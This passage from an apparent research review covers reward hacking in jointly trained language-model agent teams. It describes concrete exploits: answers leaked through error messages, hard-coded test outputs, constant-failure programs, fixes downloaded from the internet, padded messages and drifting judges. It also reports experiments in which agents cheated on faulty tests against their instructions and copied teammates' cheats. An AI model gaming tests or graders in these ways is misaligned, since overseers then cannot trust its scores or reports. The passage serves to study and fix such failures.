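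Lian and colleagues saw no clear evidence that the model added redundant branches to collect the bonus. They credit the good examples it had trained on first, a limit of 40,000 tokens per attempt, and the small size of the bonus. The gain in speed was modest. Across six benchmarks, the longest path averaged 13,200 tokens, compared with 15,100 for a model trained to reason in a single sequence. Accuracy was almost the same, at 71.9% for the branching model and 72.2% for the sequential one. On 50 timed problems, running the branches in parallel on four processors was 1.14 times as fast as writing everything in sequence on one.

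But one of their comparisons looks a lot like the failure they worried about. They trained another version with GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation, which the main version omits. The table shows results on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition.

| | Accuracy | All tokens | Longest path | All tokens ÷ longest path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the division | 79.9% | 21,100 | 16,900 | 1.25 |
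| With the division | 74.8% | 30,100 | 18,700 | 1.61 |

Going by these averages, the version with the division would get nearly twice the speed bonus for a correct answer, about 0.19 instead of 0.10. Yet it was slower and less accurate, and it looked more parallel only because it wrote 43% more text.

The division affects speed bonuses the same way it affects small bonuses for variety. When every attempt at a problem is correct, only the speed bonuses differ, and the division magnifies even a tiny difference. Lian and colleagues say that the model then learns to favor speed over correctness. Their figures suggest that optimizing for the bonus also made the model slower, though they don't show whether the extra branches were redundant or just long.

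### Loopholes in the training tasks

A team can also exploit the task itself. Zarov and colleagues checked Avalon-M1's rollouts for suspicious scores every one to three days during training. They also rebuilt the best-scoring work in each environment, a family of tasks with its own tools and grader, to see what it did. They made 305 fixes in 114 collections of environment code. Some corrected ordinary bugs, but many corrected tasks in which agents could score well without doing what was asked.

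| Problem | How the researchers changed the environments | Environments |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback or error messages contained the answer | Report only whether the work is correct, with scores and counts | 60 |
| Agents could find the solution in files, old versions or online | Remove it, or block access to it | 14 |
| A program meant to be written from scratch passed the work to an existing one | Check how the program was built before running it | 15 |
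| A program stored the answers to the public tests | Change the tests or create new ones | 2 |
| The same answer every time earned much of the score | Correct the score for chance | 16 |
| Reward grew with the number of tool calls, or doing nothing scored as well as trying | Reward only the final result, and compare it with doing nothing | 11 |
| Agents interfered with each other by using the same files, counters or graders at once | Let one agent at a time use them | 24 |

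A single agent could exploit any of the first six problems. Only the last needs several agents, and Zarov and colleagues list it as a grading fault rather than reward hacking. For example, if two agents submit at the same moment, a counter meant to allow one attempt might accept both. Zarov and colleagues don't report that teams learned to do this on purpose. So most of the hacks they found in a jointly trained team were ones a single model could have learned.

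Shared rewards and weights could still make such hacks spread faster. When one member finds the answer in an error message, the shared reward also reinforces whatever its teammates wrote when they approved or ignored the cheat. Because the members share weights, the habit can then appear in any role.

Some of these loopholes raised scores a lot. In a task to write a compiler, one agent used an existing compiler to get the results of the public test programs and stored them in a table. It scored 1,247, while the best legitimate attempt scored 289. In a graphics task, the expected result was a failure in 93% of one group of visible tests. The three best-scoring programs earned about 80% of their points by always returning a failure on those tests, and scored roughly twice as much as the best legitimate program.

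To correct for this, Zarov and colleagues sometimes used Youden's J, a standard statistic:

J = share of valid cases accepted + share of invalid cases rejected − 1

A program that rejects everything accepts none of the valid cases and rejects all of the invalid ones, so it scores 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, however many of the cases are invalid. A coin flip scores 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0, and a perfect program scores 1. An earlier grader in a cryptography task multiplied the two shares instead. The product is also 0 for a program that always gives the same answer, but it is 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.25 for a coin flip. In a simulation, a guesser scored about eight times as much as a partly working program.

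Fixing one loophole often led agents to another. After the researchers removed later versions of the code from one set of software repair tasks, agents in 24 of 66 sessions downloaded the fix from the internet instead. Those sessions averaged 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the others. Blocking the internet completely would have broken tasks that require downloading software, so the researchers restricted access to particular sites and files.

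### Padded messages and drifting judges

Zhang lists two more ways a team could exploit its reward, both involving a judge that reads what the agents write.

If a judge scores messages, agents may learn to send more or longer ones. If each relevant message earns 0.1, an agent that splits one useful report into five messages earns 0.5 instead of 0.1, and its teammates have more to read. Zhang says that researchers have observed this padding in debate teams, but gives no measurements. Avalon-M1's teams used more computation for communication as training progressed, but this isn't evidence of padding, because they earned nothing for messages as such and their task scores also rose. CoSIR avoids the problem because its agents earn nothing for repeating what everyone knows. SHARP rewards the share of tool calls that are valid rather than the number of calls, so extra calls earn nothing.

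The other worry is that a judge may change along with the agents it scores. If they share weights, any update to the agents also changes the judge. If the agents come to favor a certain kind of bad argument, the judge may come to favor it too, and scores will rise without the work improving. Rewards for agreement are an extreme case, since the agents' own answers serve as the judge. Zhang describes this drift as a known failure and says that most existing remedies detect it rather than prevent it, but again gives no measurements. For now, judge drift in jointly trained teams is plausible but unmeasured.

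In LEAD-RL, the same model acts as the orchestrator and the workers, and also checks their reports and the final answer. Its checks could become too lenient during training, but that wouldn't raise the team's reward, because a separate judge determines the reward by comparing the final answer with the correct one.

A judge that never changes can still have weaknesses that agents learn to exploit. For tasks graded against a list of criteria, Zarov and colleagues used GLM-5.2 as the judge. The same model had written the examples they first trained Avalon-M1 on, so it may give higher scores to work that resembles its own, though they didn't test this.

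### Does cheating spread between teammates?

The largest study of cheating in teams used models that had not been trained together. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents ran on six commercial models with fixed weights, and about four fifths of the agents used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. A few other tests used two open models.

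Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer. The instructions forbade writing code to satisfy particular tests. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the faulty test, or stop and report the problem. A cheating agent made its code return the wrong answer to pass the test. In teams, agents could also read a record of their teammates' submissions. In most experiments, the record labeled code as accepted if it passed the visible tests.

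When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before there was anything in the record to copy. The increase came from the team instructions rather than from having teammates. The instructions included a sentence saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When Vaid gave that sentence to single agents, 30 of 68 cheated, and when he removed it from the team instructions, only 4 of 68 did.

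Seeing a teammate cheat did have a large effect of its own. The table shows how often agents cheated, by the number of accepted cheats in the record.

| Model | None | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. In all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test instead. This may not hold for related models or other settings, since Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

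An accepted cheat might spread because it seems to be allowed or because it shows agents how to pass the test. The experiments support both explanations. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when agents were told in one added line that an audit had reversed the acceptance, so apparent permission matters. Seeing the method also seems to matter, because 68% is still high and cheating by single agents rose from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60 when they were shown the cheat as an anonymous piece of code.

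Vaid also replaced the automatic labels with an AI reviewer that read the code. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents (34%) that then saw a cheat in the record cheated themselves. It is hard to say how much of this cheating the rejected cheats caused, because the rate is far above the 6% in teams without the sentence about acceptance but almost the same as the 33% in first-round teams that had the sentence and an empty record.

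The habit of cheating lasted only as long as the conversation. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on 70% of new problems in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32% respectively. Joint training could make the habit permanent, because a cheat that passes the test also earns the reward and so changes the weights. Vaid leaves open whether a cheat that enters a training set has lasting effects. Avalon-M1's teams would be a natural place to test this, since every agent can read everything its teammates have written.

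One planted cheater was enough to start cheating spreading through networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the code of six neighbors and none of it was labeled as accepted. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But on the network's second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

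Warnings from honest agents helped if they came early enough. In one experiment with a single cheater whose code had no label, 61 of 80 agents cheated when there was no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. When the cheat was already labeled as accepted in the record, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning, compared with 20% when it had no label. Vaid therefore suggests accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, and making sure that warnings reach the team before it is accepted.
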